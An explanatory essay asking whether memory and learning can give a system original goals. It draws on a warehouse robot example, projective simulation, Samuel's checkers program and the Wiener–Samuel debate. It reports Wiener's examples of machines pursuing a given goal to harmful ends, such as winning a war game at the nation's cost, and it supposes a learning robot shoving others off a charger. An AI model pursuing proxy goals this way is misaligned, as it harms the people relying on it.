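# Whether memory and learning can give a system intrinsic goals

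## What would it mean for a system's goal to be its own?

An intrinsic goal is, roughly, a goal that belongs to the system pursuing it and not just to the people who built or use that system. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether memory and learning can give a system such goals. Some argue that a system that records and reworks its experience comes to pursue its own goals, while a simpler device only gives the responses that somebody programmed. Others reply that architecture and training still determine what a learned system does, so its goals remain those of the people who designed and trained it.

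Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, defends a version of the first view, that an agent comes to own the mechanism behind its actions by learning which behaviour succeeds. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, takes the other side about language models, arguing that training gives them "acquired preferences" and that the goals they work towards come from their users. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), current systems pursue goals that designers specify, and researchers still dispute whether a system needs goals it generates itself to have general intelligence.

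People often confuse three questions: whether a system has a goal, whether that goal is its own, and whether earlier causes determined its behaviour. A thermostat arguably has the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees, but the householder chose that temperature. If an engineer runs a simulated robot twice from the same starting state with the same random numbers, it will repeat every movement exactly. This shows that its behaviour was determined, but not whether it was pursuing a goal.

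### One robot in three versions

Suppose an engineer builds a small wheeled robot that has to recharge from a plate on a warehouse floor. A lamp hangs above the plate.

The fixed-rule robot has one instruction, which is to turn towards the brightest light and drive to it when the battery runs low. This is a programmed response, meaning an output that a designer's rule (or evolution) ties to an input and that the system's own experience never changes. If someone moves the charging plate to the far wall but leaves the lamp where it was, the robot drives to the lamp, gets no current and stops. If somebody recharges it by hand, it will make the same mistake next time. Some animal behaviour looks much the same. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook on AI, describes a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the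 ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest.

The recording robot has the light rule and a memory, an internal state that carries information about past inputs and affects later behaviour. Whenever current flows, it stores its position. When the battery next runs low, it drives to the stored position, and if it finds no current there, it follows the light rule. After the plate is moved, the robot goes to the empty spot, then to the lamp, and stops. But if it rolls over the plate in its new place while doing another job, it stores the new position and from then on goes straight there. A low battery therefore leads to different journeys at different times, but the rule that turns a stored position into a journey stays as the engineer wrote it.

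The learning robot starts with no rule about lamps or positions. It has a policy, which is the mapping from situations to actions that a system has at a given time, and the policy changes. Two further things drive the change. A reward is a numerical signal, here 1 when current flows and 0 otherwise. An update rule is the procedure, usually a designer's work, by which experience changes the system. Learning itself is a lasting change in how a system responds, which its experience causes and which tends to improve some measure of performance. (By that definition the recording robot already learns a little when it stores a new position. The difference between the two robots is one of how much of the behaviour experience can alter.)

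A small calculation makes this concrete. Räz works with a learning model called projective simulation, and the robot can borrow its simplest update rule. At a junction the robot can turn left or right. Each turn has a weight, *w*, that starts at 1, and the robot picks a turn at random with probability

P(left) = *w*(left) / (*w*(left) + *w*(right)).

The robot's chance of turning left starts at one half. Each rewarded turn adds 1 to the weight for that direction, and an unrewarded turn changes nothing. If the plate is on the left, eighteen rewarded left turns raise the left weight to 19, and the robot then goes left 95 times in 100. That figure came from the robot's trips and was never chosen by the engineer.

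When the plate moves to the right, the learning robot at first does badly, much like the other two. It keeps turning left and earns a reward only when it occasionally turns right. On average it needs about 84 more trips before the two weights are equal. Letting old weights decay speeds this up. Räz reports a test of this in which a simulated defender learns to block an attacker who signals each move with an arrow, and after 250 rounds the arrows reverse their meaning. Versions of the model that "forgot" faster recovered faster from the reversal, but their best success rate was lower when the arrows' meaning stayed the same.

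All of this depends on the update rule still running. If the engineer switches it off after training, the learning robot permanently keeps its 95 per cent preference for the left and handles a moved plate no better than the fixed-rule robot.

### How a neural network learns

A list of weights for every situation works at a single junction, but for camera images or sentences it would be impossibly long, so engineers use neural networks instead. A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input into an output using a great many adjustable numbers, also called weights. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) describes how AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, was trained. The network receives a picture and assigns a probability to each of 1,000 categories. The training program then supplies the correct label. For every weight, it works out whether a slightly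 higher or lower value would have brought the output closer to that label, and it shifts the weight a little in that direction. The program repeats this with more pictures until the network labels most pictures correctly, even though nobody has written rules for recognizing the categories.

This is supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the right answer. Heylighen explains that language models learn most of what they know in a similar way, by predicting the next word in human-written text and having their weights adjusted according to how well the prediction matched. A later stage uses human judgements of the model's answers as a reward. The weights stay frozen after training, but earlier exchanges with a user can still shape the model's next reply because they are part of its input. A model in use has this kind of memory, but its policy no longer changes, so it is closer to the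 recording robot than to the learning one.

Reinforcement learning, the method behind the learning robot, supplies only a reward, not the right answers, and the reward may arrive long after the action that made it possible. A robot that must push open a door to reach the plate gets no reward for pushing the door. Butlin calls behaviour instrumental when a system produces it because of what it contributes later. Training methods that pass credit back from a reward to earlier steps can produce instrumental door-pushing.

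Calling the reward the robot's goal is a mistake, or at least needs an argument. The reward is a signal that shapes the policy, and Ward (2025) notes in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that the trained agent may not take on the reward function as its goal. Suppose the lamp hung over the plate throughout training and the robot had a light sensor. Heading for the lamp would have earned the same rewards as heading for the plate, so the finished policy could be organised around either one.

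### What it takes to have a goal

A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about, and by which that behaviour can succeed or fail. Heylighen contrasts a ball, which rolls wherever someone pushes it and does not come back, with a thirsty animal that will travel far to find water. The second condition excludes a glacier, which, as Butlin points out, acts on its surroundings but cannot get anything wrong. A heart can do its job badly, so it has a function, but it has no goals, because a goal sets a standard for the activity of a whole system.

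Tugby's *Teleology*, a survey of the philosophy of ends and functions, allows that thermostats and house plants are arguably goal-directed. Butlin is stricter and requires a history of learning or selection of a particular kind. The fixed-rule robot shows why someone might want a stricter test. When it sits under the lamp with a dying battery, its movements fit both the description that it has failed to reach the charger and the description that it has succeeded in reaching the light. The engineer would say it has failed, but that judgment relies on the engineer's standard of success.

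*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, because attributing a goal to a system means reporting how well a certain formal model fits it. Ward's approach is similar, since he calls a system an agent to the extent that describing it in terms of beliefs and goals is useful. If the sceptics are right, the question of whose goal it is becomes harder to state but does not disappear, because only some of these descriptions will mention the designer.

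### Three senses of "intrinsic"

Suppose the robot does have the goal of reaching the charger. Whether that goal is intrinsic depends on which of three contrasts the speaker has in mind.

Intrinsic goals are sometimes contrasted with instrumental ones. In this sense, an intrinsic goal is a terminal goal, which a system pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to another. Opening the door is instrumental for the learning robot. Charging may well be terminal, if the robot's policy doesn't use charging as a step towards anything else. Even then, charging is only instrumental for the warehouse owner, who bought the robot to move boxes.

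The dispute about memory and learning is mostly about whether a system's goals are original or derived. A system has an original goal independently of the purposes of its makers or users, and a derived goal only because they have purposes for it. The fixed-rule robot's goal, if it has one, is derived, and the dispute is over whether the learning robot's goal is original. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly distinguishes weak autonomy, which is choosing actions under goals that come from outside, from strong autonomy, which is setting one's own goals and values. Russell and Norvig use "autonomy" differently, saying that an agent lacks it to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts. The learning robot could be highly autonomous by that measure, because it found the plate entirely by trial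 and error, even though the engineer decided that finding the plate counted as success.

A goal can also surprise the designer without being original. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) argues that complex artefacts can develop instrumental goals that their makers and users never intended. The learning robot might start shoving other robots off the plate. Nobody asked for that, but the robot would do it only because shoving leads to current, which the engineer rewarded.

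In psychology and machine learning, intrinsic motivation means a drive, such as curiosity, that does not depend on an outside reward. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, distinguishes motivations by their function. Intrinsic ones drive a system to acquire knowledge and skills, while extrinsic ones, such as hunger, drive an animal to acquire material resources or a robot to accomplish its user's goals. He warns that the word "intrinsic" is misleading because it suggests "internal", and both kinds of motivation involve mechanisms inside the system.

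These contrasts divide cases differently. An animal's hunger is extrinsic by Baldassarre's definition, yet no maker or user gave the animal a purpose that food serves, so its goal of eating is as good a candidate for an original goal as any. If the engineer adds a bonus to the robot's reward whenever it enters a part of the warehouse it has rarely visited, the robot has an intrinsic motivation in the technical sense, and it explores even when it doesn't need to charge. But the engineer wrote the bonus, perhaps so that the robot would find the plate sooner the next time somebody moved it, so the robot's curiosity is, on the face of it, a derived goal.

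Some authors mix these senses. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation in Intelligent Systems*, Lieberman (2020) contrasts a system's "own, internal goals" with goals that an external entity gives it, and counts the reward signal in reinforcement learning as purely extrinsic. This combines a claim about where a goal comes from with a claim about what kind of signal drives learning, and the curious robot shows that the two don't always go together. Below, "a goal of its own" means an original goal unless otherwise stated.

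### The argument from memory and learning

The steps below use these terms to reconstruct the case for learned goals. No single author defends the whole argument in this form.

1. A system that gives only programmed responses has no original goals, because its behaviour serves whatever its designer's rule serves.
2. A system with memory and learning records its experience and changes its policy in the light of it.
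3. The resulting policy comes from the system's own history, and its designer did not write it.
4. When a policy takes shape because of the outcomes that earlier behaviour led to, the system can come to have some of those outcomes as goals.
5. A goal that a system acquires in this way, through its own history, is its own and not merely its designer's.
6. Therefore a system with memory and learning can have original goals.

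Steps 2 and 3 are claims about how such systems work. Step 4 is about having a goal and step 5 is about owning it, and someone could accept either one without the other. Räz's thesis is more modest than the conclusion. He holds that learning is necessary for agency, but says outright that dependence on history is not enough for control. He also concedes that designers still choose the learning rule in the basic model. Briegel (2011), in *On machine creativity and the notion of free will*, likewise denies that memory alone gives an agent freedom of action, since an agent whose memory dictates its behaviour is still bound to its past. He suggests that the agent also needs a memory it can replay and vary without immediately acting.

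There are two objections to the argument. The determination objection is that a learned system has no goals of its own because its architecture and training fix what it does. The designer objection is that any goals it has belong to the people who chose its training.

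## Is a machine that learns still only following its program?

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished building. She wrote that it could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. If that is true of every computer, the argument from memory and learning fails at an early step, the claim that a learned policy comes from the system's own history and not from its designer.

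In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing answered a variant of Ada Lovelace's objection, that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He did not expect this to silence his critics. He gave a better reply at the end of the paper, where he proposed building a machine with a simple, childlike program and teaching it with rewards and punishments. He pointed out that the teacher would often know very little about what went on inside the machine.

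Turing also asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules are supposed to describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it. He answered that only some of the rules change, and suggested a parallel with the US Constitution, under which ordinary laws are passed and repealed.

### Samuel's checkers program

Within a decade, the debate had a working example. In 1955, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, finished his first checkers program that could learn, and he demonstrated it on television the next February. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes two learning methods he tried, one that mainly records experience and one that reworks it.

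Even without learning, the program plays by looking ahead. It lists its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on, usually at least three moves deep. It then scores each resulting position by adding up features of the board, such as how many more pieces it has than its opponent, each multiplied by a weight. Finally, it works back to the current position, assuming that it will always pick the move with the highest score and its opponent the move with the lowest. The score this gives the current position is called the backed-up score.

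In what Samuel called rote learning, the program stores positions from its games together with their backed-up scores. Suppose it looks three moves ahead in a later game and finds a stored position there. The stored score already takes account of three further moves, so the program is in effect looking six moves ahead. It saves the current position with this better score, and if a later search reaches that position, the program is in effect looking nine moves ahead. Storage was scarce, so Samuel also made the program forget. Each stored position's age rises by one about every twenty moves and halves whenever the program uses the position, and the program deletes positions that get too old.

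This worked only after Samuel gave the program what he called a sense of direction. With two kings against one, nearly every move leaves the stronger side in a winning position, so the program had no basis for choosing the move that led to the win. Samuel fixed this by shrinking a score slightly for every move it was passed back. The program then took the quickest route when winning and the slowest when losing.

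At the time of the paper, the program had about 53,000 positions on tape. It played a very good opening and recognized most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game had not improved much. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many positions to play the middle game significantly better.

Samuel's other method, learning by generalization, changes the weights in the scoring formula. Two versions of the program play each other: Alpha, which adjusts its formula as it plays, and Beta, which keeps the same formula for the whole game. At each turn, Alpha compares the score it gave the board one turn earlier with the backed-up score of the board now. Samuel called the difference delta. If the earlier score was 4 and the new one is 10, delta is +6, so the earlier score was probably too low. Alpha should then give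 more weight to the features that counted in its favour and less to those that counted against it.

For each feature, the program keeps a running figure, *C*, for how consistently the feature's sign has agreed with the sign of delta. In a slightly rearranged form, Samuel's rule is

*C*(new) = *C*(old) + (*s* − *C*(old)) / *N*

where *s* is 1 if the signs agreed this time and −1 if they did not. *N* is 16 at first and rises in steps to 256, so a single move matters less as experience builds up. A feature that starts with *C* = 0 and agrees once moves to 0.0625. The feature with the largest *C* gets the maximum weight, and the others get weights that depend on how their own *C* compares with it. If *C* turns negative, the program reverses the feature's sign, so that something it had counted as good now counts as bad.

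The formula uses 16 features at a time from a list of 38. After each move, the feature with the lowest *C* gets a mark against it, and after eight marks a feature from the reserve list replaces it. If Alpha wins the game, Beta takes over Alpha's formula. If Alpha loses three times, the program sets the most important weight in Alpha's formula to zero, in case no small change can improve the formula.

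Alpha played extremely poorly in the first seven games. By games 15 to 21, some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and by game 28 it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. The learning was erratic, though, and at least twenty different features held the top weight at some point. Samuel made several changes to steady it, and in the first 28 games of a new series Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Those games were against Beta, so the results show that Alpha was improving on its earlier formulas but not how it would do against people. Alpha never learned to open a game conventionally, and after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner.

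Samuel's best-known claim was that a computer could learn, in 8 to 10 hours of machine time, to play checkers better than the person who wrote its program. This was easier than it sounds, because Samuel was not an expert player. He later reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that a greatly improved version still could not outplay the masters.

Samuel fixed a good deal of this himself:

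- the rules of checkers and the look-ahead procedure;
- the list of 38 features, some of them loosely based on what experts look for and some that he found more or less by accident;
- the piece-advantage feature, which he kept separate from the 38 and which learning could not alter;
- the update rule, with its eight marks and three losses.

The program determined through play which 16 features were in its formula and what their weights and signs were. Samuel also wanted it to invent features, but he had found no satisfactory way to make it do so.

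The fixed piece-advantage feature was especially important. Samuel noted that if he had reversed its sign, the program would have played give-away checkers, where the aim is to lose pieces, and learning would only have made it better at that. Alpha's update rule adjusts the scoring formula so that each score resembles the score that comes later. A formula that just counted the squares on the board would do this perfectly, because that number never changes. Samuel saw this problem and prevented it by requiring the formula to include piece advantage.

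### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960) rejected the popular assumption that a machine can produce only what someone put into it, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* that May. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His main example was checkers programs, which could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He granted that the factors these programs could consider might be rigid, but said that people who had played them found originality in their tactics and even in the weights they gave those factors.

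Wiener thought that when designers program a machine to improve its own policy, they no longer understand many of the steps by which it reaches its conclusions. Since machines also work much faster than people, the designers might notice a problem too late to intervene.

Wiener's examples of harm, however, are poor evidence that machines have purposes of their own. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner by making bottles he can't sell. A machine trained on a war game wins on points at the cost of the nation's survival. Both machines pursue the goal people gave them, and Wiener advises people to make sure it is the goal they really want. In a 1952 paper, he had denied outright that the danger came from "an independent will". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes that paper with some approval but calls Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified".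 Wiener comes closest to the idea of independent goals in the 1960 article, where he compares machines to slaves and argues that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. But a slave has purposes before anyone enslaves him, so the comparison assumes that machines also have purposes of their own, which is the point in dispute.

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, the machine's apparent intentions are either those the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules. Anyone who disagrees, he adds, must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as the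 machine's.

Samuel's claim did not contradict the results of his own learning program. Wiener was mostly talking about strategies and Samuel about intentions, and a machine could find new strategies for carrying out somebody else's intention.

### Does the choice between magic and illusion hold up?

A weight in Alpha's formula that Samuel never chose can be explained without magic. The update rule produced it from a series of games, in steps that a patient person could check with pencil and paper. Samuel might fairly answer that a weight is not an intention. But then the argument has to be about what an intention is, and mentioning magic does not settle that.

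The other half of the dilemma conflates the claim that people's actions are mechanical with the claim that their will is an illusion. Many philosophers would accept something like the first claim but deny the second, because they think a will can be real and still have causes. If they are right, a machine could in principle have intentions of its own without human will being an illusion.

Samuel's claim about subsidiary intentions survives these objections, and it is strong for his own program. Suppose Alpha learns to give a heavy weight to mobility, the number of moves open to it. It does so because mobility tends to come before a rise in the score, which Samuel tied to having more pieces than the opponent. If he had reversed the sign of the piece advantage, Alpha would have learned weights that favored losing pieces.

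Yet Samuel moves too easily from the *rules* the programmer specified to the programmer's *intentions*. The loophole about counting squares shows how they can differ. Without the fixed piece-advantage feature, his update rule could have produced a formula that had nothing to do with winning, which was not what he intended. Tracing a result back to a rule somebody wrote is therefore not enough to show that the person intended it. The machine would not have had a purpose of its own either, since counting squares is hardly a goal.

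### Written rules and learned ones

A programmer can write an update rule without writing what the rule produces. Samuel's routines for learning by generalization took up about 650 machine instructions. Learning never altered these instructions, and the computer did nothing except carry them out along with the rest of the program. But learning kept changing the scoring formula, so Alpha could make different moves from the same position in game 1 and game 28 because of the games in between. Its moves were therefore not programmed responses in the sense defined earlier, even though it followed its program the whole time.

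Did the machine still produce only what had been put into it? When Alpha played a person, part of what went in came from the opponent. Wiener remarks in his later book, *God and Golem, Inc*, that a learning machine absorbs some of its playing personality from its opponents. When Alpha played Beta, the final weights followed from the program and its starting state alone, unless Samuel stepped in. He had put those weights in, in the same sense that a person who writes down the axioms of arithmetic has put in all the theorems that follow from them, including those nobody has thought of yet.

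Suppose Samuel had guessed the final weights and typed them in by hand. This program would play exactly like a trained Alpha with its learning switched off, but all its responses would be programmed. The two would differ only in how they got their weights, so anyone who thinks that learning makes a policy the system's own has to explain why that history matters.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, offer one possible explanation. They start from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between the dispositions of objects and the abilities of agents. A glass is fragile because of its structure and does not have to do anything to become or stay fragile. A pianist acquires an ability by practising and adjusting to feedback, and plays less well without more practice.

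Kasirzadeh and McGeer group rule-based programs with the glass. One example is a chess program that can lose to the same strategy repeatedly because it doesn't adapt. (Wiener makes the same point in his book, saying that a trick that beats a machine with fixed weights once will always beat it.) Kasirzadeh and McGeer argue that reinforcement-learning systems have something closer to the pianist's abilities because these systems acquire their abilities through feedback on their own actions.

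Samuel's program does not fit neatly on either side, because its features and look-ahead procedure are hand-written but its weights come from play. Kasirzadeh and McGeer point out that a trained system, unlike a pianist, can keep its ability without practice, and that an engineer can copy the whole ability into another machine. Once learning stops, a trained system therefore looks more like the glass. Kasirzadeh and McGeer call such abilities "blended" and leave open whether a system like this could ever understand the reasons for what it does.

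Their definition of practice raises a further difficulty, because it requires *intentionally* producing an approximation of the ability and then reshaping one's behaviour in response to feedback. Alpha reshaped its behaviour, but Samuel denied that it did anything intentionally. They also fault rule-based systems for not initiating their own programming, but Alpha did not initiate its own training either. The comparison explains well how learned abilities differ from programmed ones, but it doesn't establish that the learner has intentions.

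### What surprise is evidence of

A program that learns nothing can beat its author by searching through more moves than he can. He may know every rule in it and still lose, because he can't work out during a game what those rules lead to. Wiener therefore put too much weight on Samuel's loss to the program he wrote. He argues in the book that if Samuel had foreseen all the program's new habits, Samuel should have had no difficulty in defeating it.

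Whether a move is surprising also depends on the opponent's skill. A move that surprised Samuel might have looked routine to a checkers master. Wiener reports that Samuel could beat the program again after a little more instruction and practice. Samuel's improvement could make the program less surprising to him without changing the program itself, so its power to surprise him was not a sign that it had goals of its own.

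Still, Samuel neither chose nor could predict which features would end up with the largest weights. He could not have told the machine how to play better than he did, because he didn't know how. He knew only how to make it improve. So Lovelace's remark is wrong about strategies, at least if it means that people must know how to do a thing before they can build a machine that does it. Goals are different, because Alpha could change the weight and even the sign of every feature in its formula except piece advantage, which Samuel had used to define its task.

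## How can recording and reworking experience produce behaviour that nobody wrote?

Alpha, the learning version of Samuel's checkers program, could make different moves from the same position in two different games. Unless it chooses at random, a program without memory cannot do this, because its action *a* at time *t* depends only on its present input *o*:

*a*(*t*) = *f*(*o*(*t*)).

With memory, the action can depend on the whole history of inputs:

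*a*(*t*) = *f*(*o*(1), *o*(2), ..., *o*(*t*)).

Most systems keep a summary that they revise after each new input, rather than storing all their past inputs. *How to Disentangle the Past and the Future* describes a memoryless agent as one whose internal state depends only on its latest observation, so it carries nothing from the past that could help it later.

Even a device as simple as a push-button lamp has memory in this sense, because the same press turns the light on or off depending on the press before. The memory can also be outside the system. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) proves that certain observations reduce how much of its history an agent needs to store, and in its experiments, agents that could see paths on the ground needed less memory to learn a good policy. A robot that follows its own tyre marks takes different routes on different days, even if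 its controller only reacts to what is in front of it.

Nobody would say a lamp has a goal just because it stores the last button press. If memory matters to goals, it must be because of how a system uses what it stores.

### Projective simulation

Projective simulation, the learning model Räz uses, is simple enough to follow by hand. *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* (Briegel and De las Cuevas, 2011) describes an agent whose memory is a network of clips. A clip is a small piece of experience, such as a remembered sight or action. The agent's present input activates the matching clip, and activity then hops at random along the connections between clips until it reaches an action clip that makes the agent move. The agent can therefore run through remembered or invented episodes before it acts.

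Each connection has a strength, *h*, which works like the weights of the robot at the junction. The probability of hopping from one clip to another is the strength of that connection divided by the total strength of all the connections leaving the first clip.

A reward strengthens the connections that led to it. Meanwhile every connection drifts back towards its starting strength, which is 1 for a direct connection from an input to an action. For such a connection the update rule is

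*h*(new) = *h*(old) − *γ*(*h*(old) − 1) + *λ*

where *λ* is the reward, which counts only for a connection that the agent has just used, and *γ* is the rate of forgetting, between 0 and 1.

In a system with one input and two actions, A and B, each action starts with strength 1. A reward adds 1 to the strength of the rewarded action, and there is no forgetting. After three rewards for A, the strengths are 4 and 1, so the probability of A is 4/(4 + 1), or 4/5.

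Now reverse the rewards, so that only B earns them. The agent still picks A four times in five, and since failure costs A nothing, A's strength stays at 4. B gains only when the agent happens to pick it. On average the first reward for B takes 5 rounds, the second 3 and the third 2⅓, so the agent needs just over 10 rounds to bring the two actions level. (The same sum with eighteen rewards gives the 84 trips that the warehouse robot needed.)

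Forgetting speeds this up. If *γ* is 0.1 from the moment of the reversal, A loses a tenth of its excess over 1 in every round. After ten rounds its strength is about 2.05, and the chance of picking B has risen from 1 in 5 to about 1 in 3, even if the agent has not tried B once. But the agent also forgets what is still correct. At this rate no strength can rise above 11, because at 11 the agent forgets as much per round as a reward adds, so its chance of picking the right action can never exceed 11 in 12.

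### The invasion game

Briegel and De las Cuevas tested the model in the invasion game, the attacker-and-arrows test mentioned earlier. An attacker and a defender face each other at one of a row of doors. The attacker shows one of two arrows, disappears, and comes back at the next door to the left or the right. The defender earns a reward if it has moved to the same door. It can tell the arrows apart, but its program doesn't specify what they mean, so at first it blocks half the attacks.

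Over 1,000 simulated defenders, the average success rate without forgetting approached 100 per cent. When the arrows swapped meanings after 250 rounds, success in one version that Räz discusses fell from over 90 per cent to under 10 per cent before it recovered. Guessing would have blocked half the attacks, but the defenders did worse because they were still acting on experience from before the swap.

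When the attacker instead switched from red arrows to blue ones that meant the same thing, the defender had nothing to unlearn, but it had to learn the blue arrows from scratch. Briegel and De las Cuevas then added connections between the clips of arrows with the same shape. A blue arrow could now activate the clip of the matching red one, which already had a strong connection to the right move, so the defender learned faster. But if the added connections were too strong, activity could bounce between red and blue for a long time, and the defender's success rate dropped sharply when it had to move by a deadline.

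Some defenders could also check a move before making it. A tag on each connection records whether the move earned a reward last time. If activity reaches a move without a good tag, the defender stays where it is and the hopping starts again from the arrow, up to a maximum of *R* tries. Once the tags are accurate, the chance of success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*R*

where *p* is the chance of hopping to the right move on a single try. With *p* = 4/5 and two tries, the defender blocks 96 per cent of attacks instead of 80, although none of its connection strengths has changed. It gets this improvement entirely from using its record better.

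None of this requires clips in particular. Briegel and De las Cuevas found similar learning speeds with two established methods, experience replay and Dyna-style planning. Experience replay puts stored experiences through the learning rule again, and Dyna-style planning learns from imaginary experience generated by a model of the world.

### New actions from old ones

So far the defender has only chosen among moves that the designers listed. In a further version, the doors form a two-dimensional grid, and the defender has one motor for left and right and another for up and down. It first learns to answer four kinds of arrow with four straight moves. Then the attacker starts moving diagonally up and to the right, which it signals with a new arrow. The defender gets a reward of 1 for moving either right or up, because each move blocks one of the attacker's two coordinates. It would get 4 for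 doing both at once, but it has no clip for the combined move.

At first the defender learns to move right or up, each about half the time. Once the connections to both moves have grown past a threshold, the program merges the two action clips into a new one that runs both motors together. The connection to the new clip starts with the combined strength of the two old ones. If those two are equal and the other connections are negligible, the defender will try the diagonal move in about half of the next rounds, and will then come to choose it most often because it brings a larger reward.

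Nobody wrote a rule that made the defender answer that arrow with a diagonal move. The designers wrote the merging rule, its threshold and a ban on merging opposites such as left and right, and they decided that a diagonal block was worth 4. The defender's history then determined what it merged and when.

Recent software agents rework experience on a larger scale. *SimSkill* (2026) describes a language-model agent that runs traffic simulations. After each task it attempts, it stores a dated episode containing a report of what it did, a critic's verdict and any scripts it used. From these episodes it distils reusable skills and general facts, which it can look up in later tasks. The model's weights can stay frozen throughout, but the model and its files together respond differently because of their experience. The combined system therefore learns in the sense used here, although a frozen model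 alone does not. Users can also open a skill and correct it by hand, which is rarely possible with a neural network's weights.

Briegel draws a philosophical conclusion from the invented clips. A sea slug's memory, he says, changes its reflexes, but each stimulus still leads straight to a movement. In a projective-simulation agent, an invented clip can trigger a real action in the same way as a remembered one. The agent can therefore act on situations that it has composed itself and has never met. He gives chance a particular job in this. Random changes to an ordinary program would mostly wreck it, but random changes to episodes that have already worked give the agent plausible new things to try. (Briegel and Müller later used the model to argue that agency is compatible with indeterminism.)

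The diagonal move supports Briegel's claim about composition, but it is weaker support for a claim about goals. The defender composed a new way to block attacks without gaining a new reason to block them. It would have kept an invented clip only if that clip earned the reward the designers chose.

### Räz's argument about control

Räz uses the same model to defend his claim that an agent must learn in order to own the mechanism behind its actions, and so to control them.

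Räz says that the defender's move in the first round of the invasion game is not an action. The designers chose the clips, the connections and the equal strengths, and a random number settled the rest. Training changes the strengths to reflect which moves have worked, so they are now neither random nor set by the designers. Räz concludes that they are "up to the model" and can count as its reasons in a very simple sense, though he accepts that this is only a rudimentary kind of agency.

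To isolate the effect of learning, he compares the defender with three others. One has the correct moves built in from the start. Another always guesses. A third tries a move, repeats it as long as it earns a reward, and switches to the other after a failure. The success rates in the game with the reversal are as follows.

| Defender | Before the reversal | Just after it | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
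| Hard-wired | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Stay or switch | 100% after at most one mistake per arrow | one mistake per arrow | 100% |
| Projective simulation | over 90% | under 10% | over 90% |

The stay-or-switch defender does best, but Räz denies that it has even rudimentary agency. He argues that its designers have specified its response to every possible history, so it amounts to a database with an output stored for each history. Real learning, he says, requires that the function producing the output can change.

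The trouble is that the designers of projective simulation have also settled how it reacts to every possible history. With two moves and no forgetting, the probability that it moves left when it sees a given arrow is always

(1 + rewards so far for moving left at that arrow) / (2 + all rewards so far at that arrow).

This formula never changes. The strengths do, but so does the stay-or-switch defender's record of which move worked last. Both defenders' policies change while the rule that maps histories to policies stays the same. It is also unclear whether either defender contains more information than the other about what the arrows mean, since both have to find that out by trying. By the definition of learning used here, the stay-or-switch defender also learns, and rather well.

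Räz's argument is stronger for more complicated worlds. In one test, an agent must find a target in a maze with 46 open cells, where the shortest route takes 14 steps and the only reward comes at the end. Each connection the agent uses begins to "glow", the glow fades step by step, and the final reward goes mostly to the connections still glowing brightest. Over many attempts, the average journey shrinks from several hundred steps to around 15. Nobody could store the best route for every possible maze, because a grid of 10 by 10 cells, each of which may or may not be a wall, has 2^100 layouts, a number with 31 digits.

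He also describes a game in which an arrow's direction matters but its colour never repeats. The basic model treats every arrow as new, so with four possible moves it is right only a quarter of the time. A version that adds clips for categories such as "left arrow, any colour" can learn from arrows it has never seen. Räz sees this as the difference between being able to act and being unable to.

These cases show that a system with limited storage needs a compact way to benefit from experience, but not that it must learn as projective simulation does. An ordinary program could explore the maze, draw a map and calculate the shortest route, using very little memory and a method that its programmer wrote in full. Räz contrasts learning with an enormous database, but many systems fall between the two, including the map-drawing program and the recording robot.

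### One fixed function, or a very large table

The objection to Räz applies to any agent with memory, not just the one in the invasion game. However flexible the agent is, it carries out one fixed function from histories to actions (or to probabilities of actions). For a life of limited length, somebody could in principle write that function out as a table with a row for every history. A machine that only looked up entries in the table would behave exactly like the learner.

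Nobody could build such a table for any interesting case. With two arrows, two moves and two outcomes per round, 250 rounds of the invasion game have 8^250 possible histories, a number with 226 digits. The learning defender stores only four connection strengths, plus its tags if it checks its moves. (*Quantum reinforcement learning in dynamic environments* (2025) classes projective simulation as a "tabular" method, but that table lists pairs of inputs and actions, not whole histories.) Still, anyone who argues that learning creates goals should explain what the giant table would lack, and the table's size does not obviously answer that question.

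The learner and the table differ in structure and origin, although an observer who saw only their behaviour would find no difference. Changing one strength in the learner alters its behaviour after a vast number of histories, whereas changing one row of the table alters a single response. The table would also be hard to explain without the learner, since the obvious way to fill it in would be to run the learner on every history and copy down the results.

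If having a goal is purely a matter of how behaviour is organised, then the table has whatever goals the learner has. Anyone who denies that the table has those goals needs a further condition for having a goal. Fred Dretske looked for it in the system's learning history, while others look at how the system's parts affect one another when it acts.

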